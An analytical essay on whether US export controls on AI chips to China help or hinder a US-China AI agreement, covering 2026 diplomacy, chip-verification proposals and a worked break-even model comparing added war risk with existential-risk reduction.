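Export controls let the United States offer China access to chips that Chinese companies are short of, in return for limits on AI. But the controls also give Chinese leaders a reason to distrust any such offer, and they push Chinese companies towards Chinese-made chips, which makes the offer less valuable each year. The two governments discussed AI several times in 2026 while the controls were in force, but the United States kept chips out of the bargaining, and neither government accepted a limit on how quickly it develops AI.

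### What the controls could buy

A trade works only if China wants the chips, and executives at Chinese AI companies say they want them. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, as saying in May 2025 that the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources was the most severe problem. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

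The Chinese government's behaviour is harder to interpret, but Beijing seems willing to do without the older H200 to protect Chinese chipmakers, while not wanting to lose the newer chips that Chinese companies rent. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own range of chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. But Beijing protested when BIS restricted rented compute that month. The Institute for Progress had forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from foreign data centres by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

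A long American lead might also make China more willing to accept limits, because a country that expects to lose a race gains more from stopping it. But the country in front gains less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winning the race is worth 1 to either country, losing is worth 0.2 and a disaster is worth 0. An unrestrained race has a 40% chance of ending in disaster, and an agreement cuts that to 10%. Being equal is worth 0.6 to each country. If the agreement instead kept the United States somewhat ahead, that outcome would be worth 0.7 to the United States and 0.5 to China.

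| Outcome | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Race in which the US has a 60% chance of beating China if there is no disaster | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Race in which that chance is 90% | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Agreement between equals | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Agreement that keeps the US ahead | 0.63 | 0.45 |

In the closer race, both countries prefer an agreement between equals to racing. If the controls raise the American chance of winning to 90%, China wants that agreement even more, but the United States would now rather race. Both would still gain from an agreement that kept the United States ahead, so a long American lead need not prevent a deal, though China may find those terms humiliating.

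American beliefs about the danger matter even more. A president who put the chance of disaster at 20% would value the second race at 0.74 and refuse both agreements. Trump may be close to this position. After his September meeting with Xi, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

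Inspectors could also check an agreement by counting chips. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) points out that many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in data centres large enough to declare (interview for 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

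The other 1% would come to about 200,000 H100-equivalents. A developer that gathered them all and ran them at 40% of their peak speed could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten weeks. Kokotajlo thinks a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared ones. That is plausible while the declared projects keep improving, but during a long pause a secret project would have time to catch up.

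The ban on chip sales makes chips harder to count. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers supplied about a third of the compute inside China, and the owners of those chips would probably want an amnesty before declaring them. The ban also sends customers to Chinese chipmakers, whose output American officials cannot track. The restrictions on chip-making machinery, however, make counting easier by limiting the number of factories inspectors would need to watch.

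### Why they might put an agreement out of reach

alesziegler, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an agreement needs both leverage and trust, and that the United States already has plenty of leverage through its general power. Trust is much scarcer, so a measure that adds leverage and destroys trust could make a deal less likely. For example, suppose the controls raise the chance that China wants an agreement from 50% to 60%, but lower the chance that it would believe American promises from 40% to 30%. The chance of having both falls from 20% to 18%.

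On this view, lifting the controls would repair only some of the damage. An opponent in the same discussion replied that the world is much more likely to rely on an American lead than on an agreement, and that easing the controls unilaterally would hardly change the odds of a deal. alesziegler accepts that the controls help if the main hope is an American lead, but wants governments to try for an agreement first.

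The opponent's point about unilateral easing seems right for now. As alesziegler observes, neither the Biden nor the Trump administration imposed or kept the controls to negotiate a pause, so the US government was not going to use the leverage from the controls, or the goodwill from easing them, to seek one. Trust built now might still matter to a later government that wanted a deal.

Beijing's response to Amodei's September 2026 essay shows how hard it is to combine an offer of cooperation with tighter controls. Amodei proposed eventual coordination with authoritarian governments, but he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry responded to the company executive's personal essay as if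 it were American policy, calling it more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in AI.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published criticism of the plan from three researchers. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admits pacing AI will need China's cooperation, yet is openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at a Shenzhen institute, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as deciding national security and the future of civilisation.

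A state newspaper chose these experts, so their remarks are a better guide to the official line than to the range of Chinese opinion. Xiang's complaint is still serious. Amodei wants the lead so that American companies can slow down without being overtaken, but his plan would have China accept limits when it is further behind than it is today.

The leverage from export controls may also run out. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint, because smuggling is widespread, developers can improve models through better algorithms, and countries gain as much from spreading AI through the economy as from building the best model. China is still short enough of compute that this conclusion is premature. But if the shortage is worst between 2027 and the end of the decade, as the forecasts for Huawei suggest, offering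 access to American chips will probably win larger concessions in those years than later.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two sides described their aim as a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai judged that the visit had helped to make dialogue on AI more pragmatic. Specialists consulted by Stanford University's DigiChina project for *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would achieve. Beijing also wanted to prevent further tariffs and export controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026). That suggests the threat of new controls gave Washington some influence, though it doesn't show what Washington used it for.

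On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He described this as a means of communication, not a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the talks had excluded controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), those controls are the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

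Xi came to Washington later that week. The White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which used Trump's preferred name for AI. It was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would disclose (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to China's account, Xi offered to continue the dialogue and to work jointly against the misuse of AI (Stan 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

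Six days later, as Trump set off for his third meeting with Xi, BIS announced the restrictions on remote access. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action over technology before such meetings. A spokesman for the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

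After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. He also said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

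These meetings are evidence that the US and China can cooperate on AI despite chip controls. In November 2024, while the ban on selling China the best chips was in force, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that China was keeping the latest chip dispute separate from the trade truce. But he added that Beijing had a "re-escalation switch" if Washington's next move went further.

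However, the two governments have agreed only to a hotline and a principle about military decisions, neither of which requires them to slow AI development or admit inspectors. Washington has not used chips to ask for more, either. When it reopened H200 sales in January, it sought no known commitment on AI safety in return. So the 2026 talks have not tested whether the controls would help or hinder an agreement that did require slower development or inspections. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, with AI regulation among the subjects, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German report for investors.

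### Could Washington offer chips on safer terms?

Researchers and officials have suggested several ways to give China some access to chips without giving up all the benefits of the controls.

| Design | What China would gain | What others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in return for safety assurances | The right to buy the best chips if it met agreed standards | Large training runs, security, safety tests and the whereabouts of chips |
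| Compute for rent, not for sale | Use of the best chips, but no stock of its own | Who the customer is, and how many chips it uses for how long |
| Chips that report their location or use | Easier licences, because sellers could detect smuggling | Where a chip is, or whether it is busy with undeclared work |
| Controls that lapse under an agreement | A known way to end the controls | Whatever the agreement requires |

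Belfield calls the first of these a Secure Chips Agreement and models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not comply with international safeguards. A new international AI agency would set safety and security standards, and member countries would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that met them. The standards might require a developer to report a large training run in advance, assess its risks, protect the model against theft and let outsiders test it.

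Governments could build this up in phases. Chip companies would first record each transfer of an advanced chip in a registry, and Belfield thinks reports from only six firms, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to start. Auditors would then check at random for missing chips, and manufacturers would add security features to the chips. A country's access would not depend on its compliance with the agency's standards until the last phase. To protect trade secrets, inspectors could examine only a few randomly chosen racks in the largest data centres.

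Unlike the existing ban, this plan would give China a way to earn access to chips. But Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, because of general hostility, Chinese objections to the controls and fears of Chinese espionage. If a group of American allies decided whether China deserved chips, that would look to Beijing much like the controls it already resents. The plan might also take too long. The International Atomic Energy Agency took thirteen years to agree on its model terms for inspections, and Belfield allows for the AI institutions taking years or decades.

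Renting out chips has a practical advantage over selling them, since a supplier can end a rental within hours, while a chip sold to China can work there for years. Yet American policy in late 2026 comes close to favoring sales over rentals, since the government licenses sales of the H200 but restricts rentals above a fairly low limit.

The November rule could still support a rental scheme. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, and a data centre needs permission if it later starts supplying Chinese companies above the limit. BIS could grant that permission if the Chinese customer agreed to report its large training runs. The customer could then use newer chips than it can buy, but it would have to keep its models on servers that Washington could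 cut off, and recent policy gives it little reason to trust that Washington wouldn't.

In July 2025, the White House recommended exploring chips that can confirm their own location, although nobody had settled how this would work or what it would cost (TimesLIVE, 2025). Members of Congress want to make such checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, but some technology policy experts foresaw difficulties with a mandate (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Location checks would mainly help against smuggling, because a chip's location does not show what it is computing.

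Checking how chips are used is harder. Belfield describes a proposal in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run cannot solve it in time, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the chip's work. If a developer had secretly diverted 5% of its chips, an auditor who tested 60 chips from the developer's whole stock would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one diverted chip. The test works only on chips the auditor knows about, so it needs a registry.

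China has less reason to welcome such checks if they apply only to its own purchases. An analysis from Fudan University warns that the United States may want to monitor licensed chips throughout their working life, on top of detailed checks on the buyer's ownership and funds. A system that also monitored American data centres would be easier for Beijing to accept, and it would give China some information about American AI in return.

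Letting the controls lapse under an agreement would address the complaint that China can do nothing to end them. alesziegler suggests that Washington should negotiate with China first and, if China refuses, openly impose controls in response, as Western governments sanctioned Russia for invading Ukraine. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs argues against bargaining with the controls at all, because allies have less reason to cooperate if Washington might trade the controls away, and because companies will hold on to Chinese customers in the hope of easier rules.

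That objection is strongest against trading chips for farm purchases or tariff cuts, where nobody can predict the terms. Published safety conditions would create less uncertainty. The United States could also release chips in yearly instalments, each after a successful inspection. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, so a shipment equal to 10% of one quarter's world sales would equal only about 0.6% of a quarter's sales three years later. China would still need the next instalment, so the United States would keep much of its leverage. However, China would need to believe that the next president would honour the schedule.

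### Chips in "AI 2040: Plan A"

The most detailed proposal for a joint slowdown is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The organisation calls it Plan A because it recommends this course rather than predicting it. Under the plan, both countries ban runaway intelligence explosions, publish their AI research and allow other companies and countries to catch up. Each government regulates its own companies while the other verifies what is happening.

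The United States and China would enforce the deal by regulating AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and admit inspectors, and owners would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, software on the chips would let either government halt them at any time. Kokotajlo estimates that the first verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

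The plan would replace a ban that only one country controls with a shared power to stop AI development. China would gain access to research and time to catch up, so the United States would give up the lead that the export controls exist to protect. If the deal collapsed after several years, both countries would have far more compute than when they signed, and a new race could be faster. Kokotajlo therefore wants them to destroy the data centres built under the deal if it collapses.

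In the meantime, the steps he recommends include tracking chips and either enforcing the export controls or repealing them. He does not appear to favour half-enforced controls, which leave China with many unregistered chips. He also now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That would partly address Xiang's complaint, since Washington would accept limits before asking China to.

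Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the AI 2040 plan avoids the hardest part of the negotiation. Giving China algorithms and time to catch up makes a deal attractive to Beijing but probably unacceptable to Washington, while a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Even good verification can show only whether each side is keeping to the terms, so it cannot settle who should be ahead. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says the plan explains how governments would see each other's compute but lacks procedures for making decisions.

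Kokotajlo's team estimates a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, though he considers every alternative worse.

### Has the chip dispute damaged other cooperation?

Clare asked in 2022 whether tension over the controls would hamper cooperation on other global dangers. The evidence on nuclear weapons is mostly reassuring, because the two countries have cooperated while chip controls were in place, though more through statements than actions. To Vima (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they jointly declared at the May 2026 summit that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon. They also confirmed a shared goal there of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea, according to Commersant. In September they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump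 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

China has broken off cooperation with the United States before, but mainly over Taiwan. It withdrew from climate talks in 2022, before the chip controls existed, and suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. The controls may have added to the general hostility behind such decisions, but China did not give them as the reason.

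The export controls' effect on pandemic cooperation is harder to trace, because the dispute over the origins of COVID-19 had already damaged relations between the two countries on public health by 2020, more than two years before the first controls.

alesziegler suggests a less obvious cost. Countries that avoid starting wars can normally expect to trade freely in widely used goods, while governments reserve harsh restrictions for pariah states such as Russia. If China faces such restrictions without having attacked anyone, it has less reason to avoid becoming a pariah. The argument would be stronger if the controls covered most trade. China still sells the United States a great many other goods, and it would risk losing that market, along with much of its trade with American allies, if it invaded Taiwan.

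## How much added war risk would cancel the benefit?

If the published estimates are roughly right, the controls stop lowering total existential risk once they add about one to three percentage points to the probability of a war between the United States and China. That range depends on several guesses, and other reasonable guesses raise it to ten points or more. The biggest unknown is how much a war would raise existential risk. If the controls push American developers to race instead of giving them time for safety work, the controls would have to make war less likely to avoid raising total risk.

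### The formula

Let *E0* be the existential risk if there is no war and *Ew* the risk if there is one. Let *p* be the probability of war without the controls. Total existential risk is then the average of the two, weighted by how likely each case is:

(1 − *p*) × *E0* + *p* × *Ew*

The controls raise the probability of war by *d*. They also make AI safer, which cuts existential risk by *b*, and for now *b* is the same whether or not there is a war. With the controls, the total is:

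(1 − *p* − *d*) × (*E0* − *b*) + (*p* + *d*) × (*Ew* − *b*)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the change that the controls cause:

*d* × (*Ew* − *E0*) − *b*

Export controls lower existential risk by *b* through safer AI. They also raise it by the added chance of war, *d*, multiplied by the amount a war adds to existential risk, *Ew* − *E0*. The two effects cancel at the break-even war risk, *d* = *b*/(*Ew* − *E0*). If the controls add more war risk than that, they raise total existential risk.

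The break-even does not depend on the original probability of war, *p*, so someone who thinks a war is 2% likely will get the same figure in percentage points as someone who thinks it is 20% likely. One added point is a much bigger relative change for the first person, though, because it raises their estimate by half.

The benefit might not be the same in war and peace. A government at war might ignore the safety work that a longer lead had paid for. If the cut is *b0* in peace and *bw* in war, the break-even becomes:

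((1 − *p*) × *b0* + *p* × *bw*) / (*Ew* − *E0* + *b0* − *bw*)

Suppose the chance of war is 10%, a war would add 5 percentage points of existential risk, and the controls lower existential risk by 0.5 points in peace. If they lower it equally in war, they could raise the chance of war by 10 points before the benefit is canceled. If they don't lower it at all in war, that limit falls to about 8 points. The difference is modest because war is unlikely, so the simpler formula, which assumes an equal reduction in war and peace, is good enough for most purposes.

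### A worked example

Suppose the controls add five months to the American lead, slightly more than the four months by which, on a rough estimate, they have delayed Chinese models. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance that developers spend the extra time on safety, which they have so far done only in part, and that each month spent this way lowers existential risk by 0.4 percentage points. Then *b* is 5 × 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.5 points. If a war would raise existential risk from 10% to 15%, the break-even is 0.5/5, or 10 points of added war risk. For example, if the chance of war were 5% without the controls, they would have to raise it above 15% to do more harm than good.

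The break-even is much lower with inputs less favorable to the controls. If *b* is 0.1 points and a war would add 10 points of existential risk, the break-even is a 1-point increase in the chance of war, so a rise from 5% to 6% would cancel the benefit. The studies of trade and conflict implied a smaller rise, about 0.15 points from a 5% starting chance, but they did not cover a preventive attack over AI.

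The 0.4 points a month is an assumption with no published source. The nearest published estimate, from McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), is that a year of work on alignment removes about one percentage point of risk, or 0.08 points a month. With five months and a 25% chance, that makes *b* about 0.1 points, the figure in the less generous example.

McAleese first estimated how likely a superintelligence built in 2022 would be to cause an existential catastrophe. With no alignment work at all, the probability might be 90% or more. Ord had put the risk from AI this century at 10%, but he assumed that people would work hard to reduce it. McAleese chose 50%, a value in between, and guessed that researchers would need about fifty years to bring the risk close to zero, an average fall of about one percentage point a year.

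Progress might not be so steady. It may slow as researchers solve the easiest problems first, but the number of researchers also grows each year, and their work becomes more relevant as the systems they study come to resemble the first superintelligence. McAleese guessed that these effects would combine into roughly a straight line, and accepted an estimate within a factor of ten of the truth. That is precise enough for comparing the risks from AI and asteroids, but too imprecise here, because a tenfold error could move the break-even from 1 percentage point to 10.

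A month of safety work could soon be worth more than McAleese's figure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a burst of progress once researchers have an AGI system, because they can then study it directly and use it to help with the research. He suggests that the fastest progress would last weeks or months, followed by perhaps a year of slower but still rapid gains. Amodei similarly argues that today's models give researchers much more to study than those of 2023 did. If they are right, 0.4 points a month may be realistic for a short period. But the controls would provide that benefit only if the lead still exists when the period begins and the leading developer chooses to use it then.

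### How large is the existential risk from AI?

Ord's 10% is among the best-known estimates. McAleese also cites a 2014 survey in which experts gave human-level AI an 18% chance, on average, of causing an existential catastrophe, and a later one in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that in a more recent poll by the research group AI Impacts, half of the AI researchers who answered put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5% or more. It also reports criticism of the poll's framing, which may have influenced the answers.

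The 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower figures. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Superforecasters and experts have forecast about equally well so far, so their record does not show which group to believe. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found this by checking the participants' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

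Some researchers consider the danger far greater. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They think this would probably lead to human extinction, though they give no numerical probability. They want governments to build the means to halt AI development everywhere, and they consider both an American national project and today's lightly regulated competition unacceptably dangerous.

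### Four views compared

We can use these estimates to calculate the break-even point for people with very different views of AI. For each case in the table, we assume five months of extra lead and a 25% chance that developers spend it on safety.

| View | Risk without war (*E0*) | Risk with war (*Ew*) | Cut in risk from the controls (*b*) | Break-even war risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk is high | 50% (published) | 60% (assumed) | 0.1 points (published rate) | 1 point |
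| AI risk is low | 1% (published) | 1.22% (mostly assumed) | 0.002 points (rate adapted from a published one) | 0.9 points |
| The controls speed up racing | 10% (published) | 15% (assumed) | −0.15 points (assumed loss, published rate) | −3 points |
| War delays AI | 10% (published) | 13.5% (assumed delay, published rate) | 0.1 points (published rate) | 3 points |

The high-risk case uses McAleese's estimates that the risk from AI is 50% and that a year of safety work removes one percentage point of it. It assumes that a war would raise the risk by a fifth, to 60%. The low-risk case starts from the superforecasters' 1% for extinction from all causes and treats all of it as risk from AI. As in McAleese's estimate, a year of safety work removes a fiftieth of the risk, which is 0.02 points here. This case also assumes that a war would raise the risk by a fifth, and it adds 0.02 points for direct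 nuclear extinction, the highest figure the superforecasters' answers allow.

These two views differ fifty-fold on the danger of AI but have almost the same break-even increase in war risk. If the controls cut existential risk by one fraction of its level and a war raises it by another, the break-even is the first fraction divided by the second, and the level cancels out. In the high-risk case, the controls remove about 0.2% of the risk and a war adds 20% to it, so the break-even is 1 percentage point. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still agree about the controls, provided they agree on how much safety work helps and how much a war would hurt.

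A superforecaster might reject the assumption that war makes AI more dangerous, perhaps because they think AI will never be powerful enough for that to matter. That would leave only the 0.02 points of direct nuclear risk, and the break-even would rise to about 10 points. But the benefit and the harm would both be tiny, so someone who holds this view has little reason to judge the controls by their effect on existential risk.

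In the racing case, the controls lead American developers to believe they are in a contest they must win, so they do three months less safety work. At McAleese's rate, that adds 0.25 points of risk. The longer lead still removes 0.1 points, so the controls raise AI risk by about 0.15 points. The break-even is −3 points, so the controls would have to make war 3 points less likely to compensate. They might do this if they kept China from overtaking the United States, but if they made war any more likely, they would increase the risk from both AI and war.

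A small amount of racing would be enough to produce this result. Five months with a 25% chance of being used well equals an average of 1.25 months of safety work, so the benefit disappears if the controls cause American developers to lose more than about five weeks of that work. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of war as high if the US government races to control advanced AI and medium if private companies continue much as they do now. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as high in both cases. On those ratings, moving towards a national race increases the risk of war without making AI safer.

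In the last case, a war would raise existential risk from 10% to 15% if AI kept advancing, but the loss of Taiwan's factories delays AI by a year and a half. If researchers keep reducing the risk at McAleese's rate of one point a year, they remove 1.5 points during the delay, so a war adds only 3.5 points. The break-even increase in the chance of war then rises from about 2 percentage points to about 3. The length of the delay is a guess, and researchers in a country at war might get much less done. With a five-year delay, the formula would cancel all 5 points and show no net increase in existential risk from war.

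### Which input matters most?

The break-even increase in the chance of war equals the extra lead in months, times the chance that developers spend it on safety, times the risk removed per month, divided by the risk that a war adds. Doubling any of the first three doubles the break-even and doubling the last halves it, so the one people know least about can change the result most.

The next table changes one input at a time from a baseline of five months of extra lead, a 25% chance of good use, McAleese's rate and a war that adds 5 percentage points to existential risk. At that baseline, the controls break even if they raise the chance of war by 2.1 percentage points. The ranges are judgements about what an informed person might believe.

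| Input | Range | Break-even war risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extra lead | 2 to 12 months | 0.8 to 5 points |
| Chance that developers spend it on safety | 10% to 50% | 0.8 to 4 points |
| Risk removed per month | 0.08 to 0.4 points | 2.1 to 10 points |
| Safety work lost to racing | 3 months to none | −3 to 2.1 points |
| Existential risk added by a war | 10 to 0.1 points | 1 to more than 100 points |

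The severity of a war matters most by far. The low end of its range comes from Clare, who estimates that a great-power war would carry an existential risk of about 0.1% to 4%. At 0.1%, even a certain war would not cancel a benefit of 0.1 points, which is why the figure in the last row is impossible.

Ord's figure of about 1.7 points for the threat of great-power war suggests that the risk added by each war is nearer the top of Clare's range. If all of that danger comes from wars that actually happen, and the chance of such a war is 45%, as Clare estimates, each war adds about 3.7 points. With *b* at 0.1 points, the break-even would be just under 3 points of added war risk. The 3.7 figure may be too high for war alone, since Ord's figure also covers hostility short of war. But a war fought while two countries were close to superintelligence could be far more dangerous than the average great-power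 war this century.

Someone who is unsure how bad a war would be should average the possible increases in existential risk, not the break-evens. If a war is equally likely to add 0.1 or 10 points, the average is about 5, and with *b* at 0.1 points the break-even is about 2 points. Averaging the two break-evens instead would give more than 50 points, which is far too high because most of the expected harm comes from the severe case. Even a small chance that a war would be extremely dangerous therefore greatly lowers the break-even.

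Racing has a narrower range than severity, but it is the only input in the table that can change the sign of *b*. If the controls cause enough racing, they raise existential risk even with no effect on war. The other inputs only affect how much added war risk would cancel the benefit.

### What does a delay cost?

The calculation so far leaves out the risk from delay itself. If AI as a whole arrives later, the world spends longer exposed to dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence might end, for example by designing defences against new diseases or helping governments avoid wars.

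In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as a large asteroid strike, builds up for as long as the world remains vulnerable to it. A step risk, also called a transition risk, comes from a single change, such as building the first superintelligence. Waiting adds to state risks, but it may reduce a step risk if people use the time to prepare.

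McAleese uses Ord's figures to compare the benefit and the risk of waiting a year. Ord puts existential risk over a century at about 1 in 10,000 from all natural causes together, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. These add up to about 0.003 percentage points a year. If a year of alignment work removes one percentage point of existential risk, waiting a year removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

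Other new technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen man-made dangers another 1 in 30, and other man-made dangers 1 in 50. Together they come to about 8%, nearly as much as his figure for AI. McAleese treats these as step risks too, since each arrives with a particular technology. An aligned superintelligence that came first might help people survive these technologies. If they came first, humanity would have to survive them without its help and then face the risk from AI as well.

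McAleese estimates that delay raises total risk if each year without superintelligence adds more than about one percentage point of risk from other causes. Spread evenly over the century, the 8% risk is about 0.08 points a year, a twelfth of the reduction McAleese expects from a year of alignment work. Speeding up AI would therefore make sense only if the order in which technologies arrive mattered much more than this average suggests.

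Delay adds even less risk in the case of export controls, because the first superintelligence arrives later only if American developers slow down. A 25% chance of a five-month delay is an average delay of 1.25 months. Even counting all of Ord's 8%, this adds about 0.009 percentage points of risk, compared with a benefit of 0.1 points. In the central case, the added war risk that would cancel the benefit falls from 2.1 points to 1.9.

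A pause might fall in years that are more dangerous than the average for this century. Bostrom warns that the world could become more dangerous just before AGI, as specialised AI spreads the ability to make biological weapons, allows huge swarms of autonomous drones or raises the stakes enough to set off a major war. If those dangers added one percentage point of existential risk a year, they would cancel the benefit of waiting at McAleese's rate of AI risk reduction. If waiting instead reduced AI risk by 0.4 points a month, or nearly 5 a year, it would still lower total risk substantially.

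Bostrom credits a 2021 model by Binder with a general rule for when to stop delaying superintelligence. Humanity reaches a good outcome only if it survives until the launch and the launch then goes well. It should therefore keep waiting as long as the chance of a good launch is growing by a larger percentage than the chance of surviving until then is shrinking. Suppose the risk of a bad launch falls by a tenth each year. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, the best time to launch is when the risk of a bad launch has fallen to about 1%, or to about 9% if the other dangers carry a 1% risk a year.

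The rule also implies that a government expecting an attack would accept a riskier AI, because it faces a much higher yearly danger of its own destruction than humanity as a whole does. If the controls convinced China's leaders that the United States meant to destroy their government, those leaders might stop waiting once the AI's risk fell to 9%, rather than 1%, and existential risk would rise even if no war followed. This effect lowers *b*, but it is easy to miss because estimates of *b* are usually based only on what American developers do.

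Delay looks far worse to someone who counts only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom argues that superintelligence could cure most of the diseases that kill them. He supposes that people would live another 40 years on average without it, and 1,400 with it. On those numbers, launching immediately raises life expectancy if the chance that AI kills everyone is below about 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is roughly 40.

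On that way of counting, a delay of 1.25 months would lead to about 6.5 million deaths, if superintelligence would have prevented every death from its first day. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save about 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive, on average, so the two nearly cancel. If each month of delay cut the risk by 0.4 points, the controls would save about 40 million people on average, and the delay would be clearly worthwhile.

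Even on this view, the best plan in many of Bostrom's models is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, when safety work is progressing fastest. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or secret programmes, accusations of cheating might lead to conflict, and better hardware might accumulate and cause AI to advance explosively once the pause ends.

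haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom deliberately left out future generations, whose possible loss is the main reason many philosophers treat extinction as so much worse than other disasters. If they count at all heavily, a small cut in existential risk is worth far more than a short delay costs. So Bostrom's paper is a serious argument against very long delays for the sake of people now living, but it has little bearing on whether the controls lower existential risk.

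### Where the arithmetic can mislead

The break-even of 2.1 points is calculated from several guesses, because nobody has measured how likely developers are to use extra time well or how much a war would raise existential risk. The published inputs also cover different outcomes and periods. The tournament's organisers counted only the near-total extinction of humanity by 2100, while Ord included any permanent loss of its potential and looked as far as 2120. The results can show whether the break-even is nearer 1 point or 10, but they are not accurate to a tenth of a point.

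The inputs also depend on one another. The formula treats the added war risk, the severity of a war and the benefit of safer AI as separate, but all three are probably larger if AI is about to become decisive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two equally likely possibilities:

- AI will soon be decisive. The controls add 4 points to the chance of war, a war adds 10 points of existential risk, and safer AI removes 0.3.
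- AI will develop gradually. The controls add nothing to the chance of war, a war adds 1 point of existential risk, and safer AI removes 0.05.

The controls raise existential risk by 0.1 points in the first case and lower it by 0.05 in the second, so on average they raise it by 0.025. But someone who averaged each input separately would get 2 added points of war risk, 5.5 points of added severity and a benefit of 0.175, and would conclude that the controls lower existential risk by about 0.065 points. Averaging first gives the wrong answer because the controls are most likely to cause a war in the case where a war would be worst.

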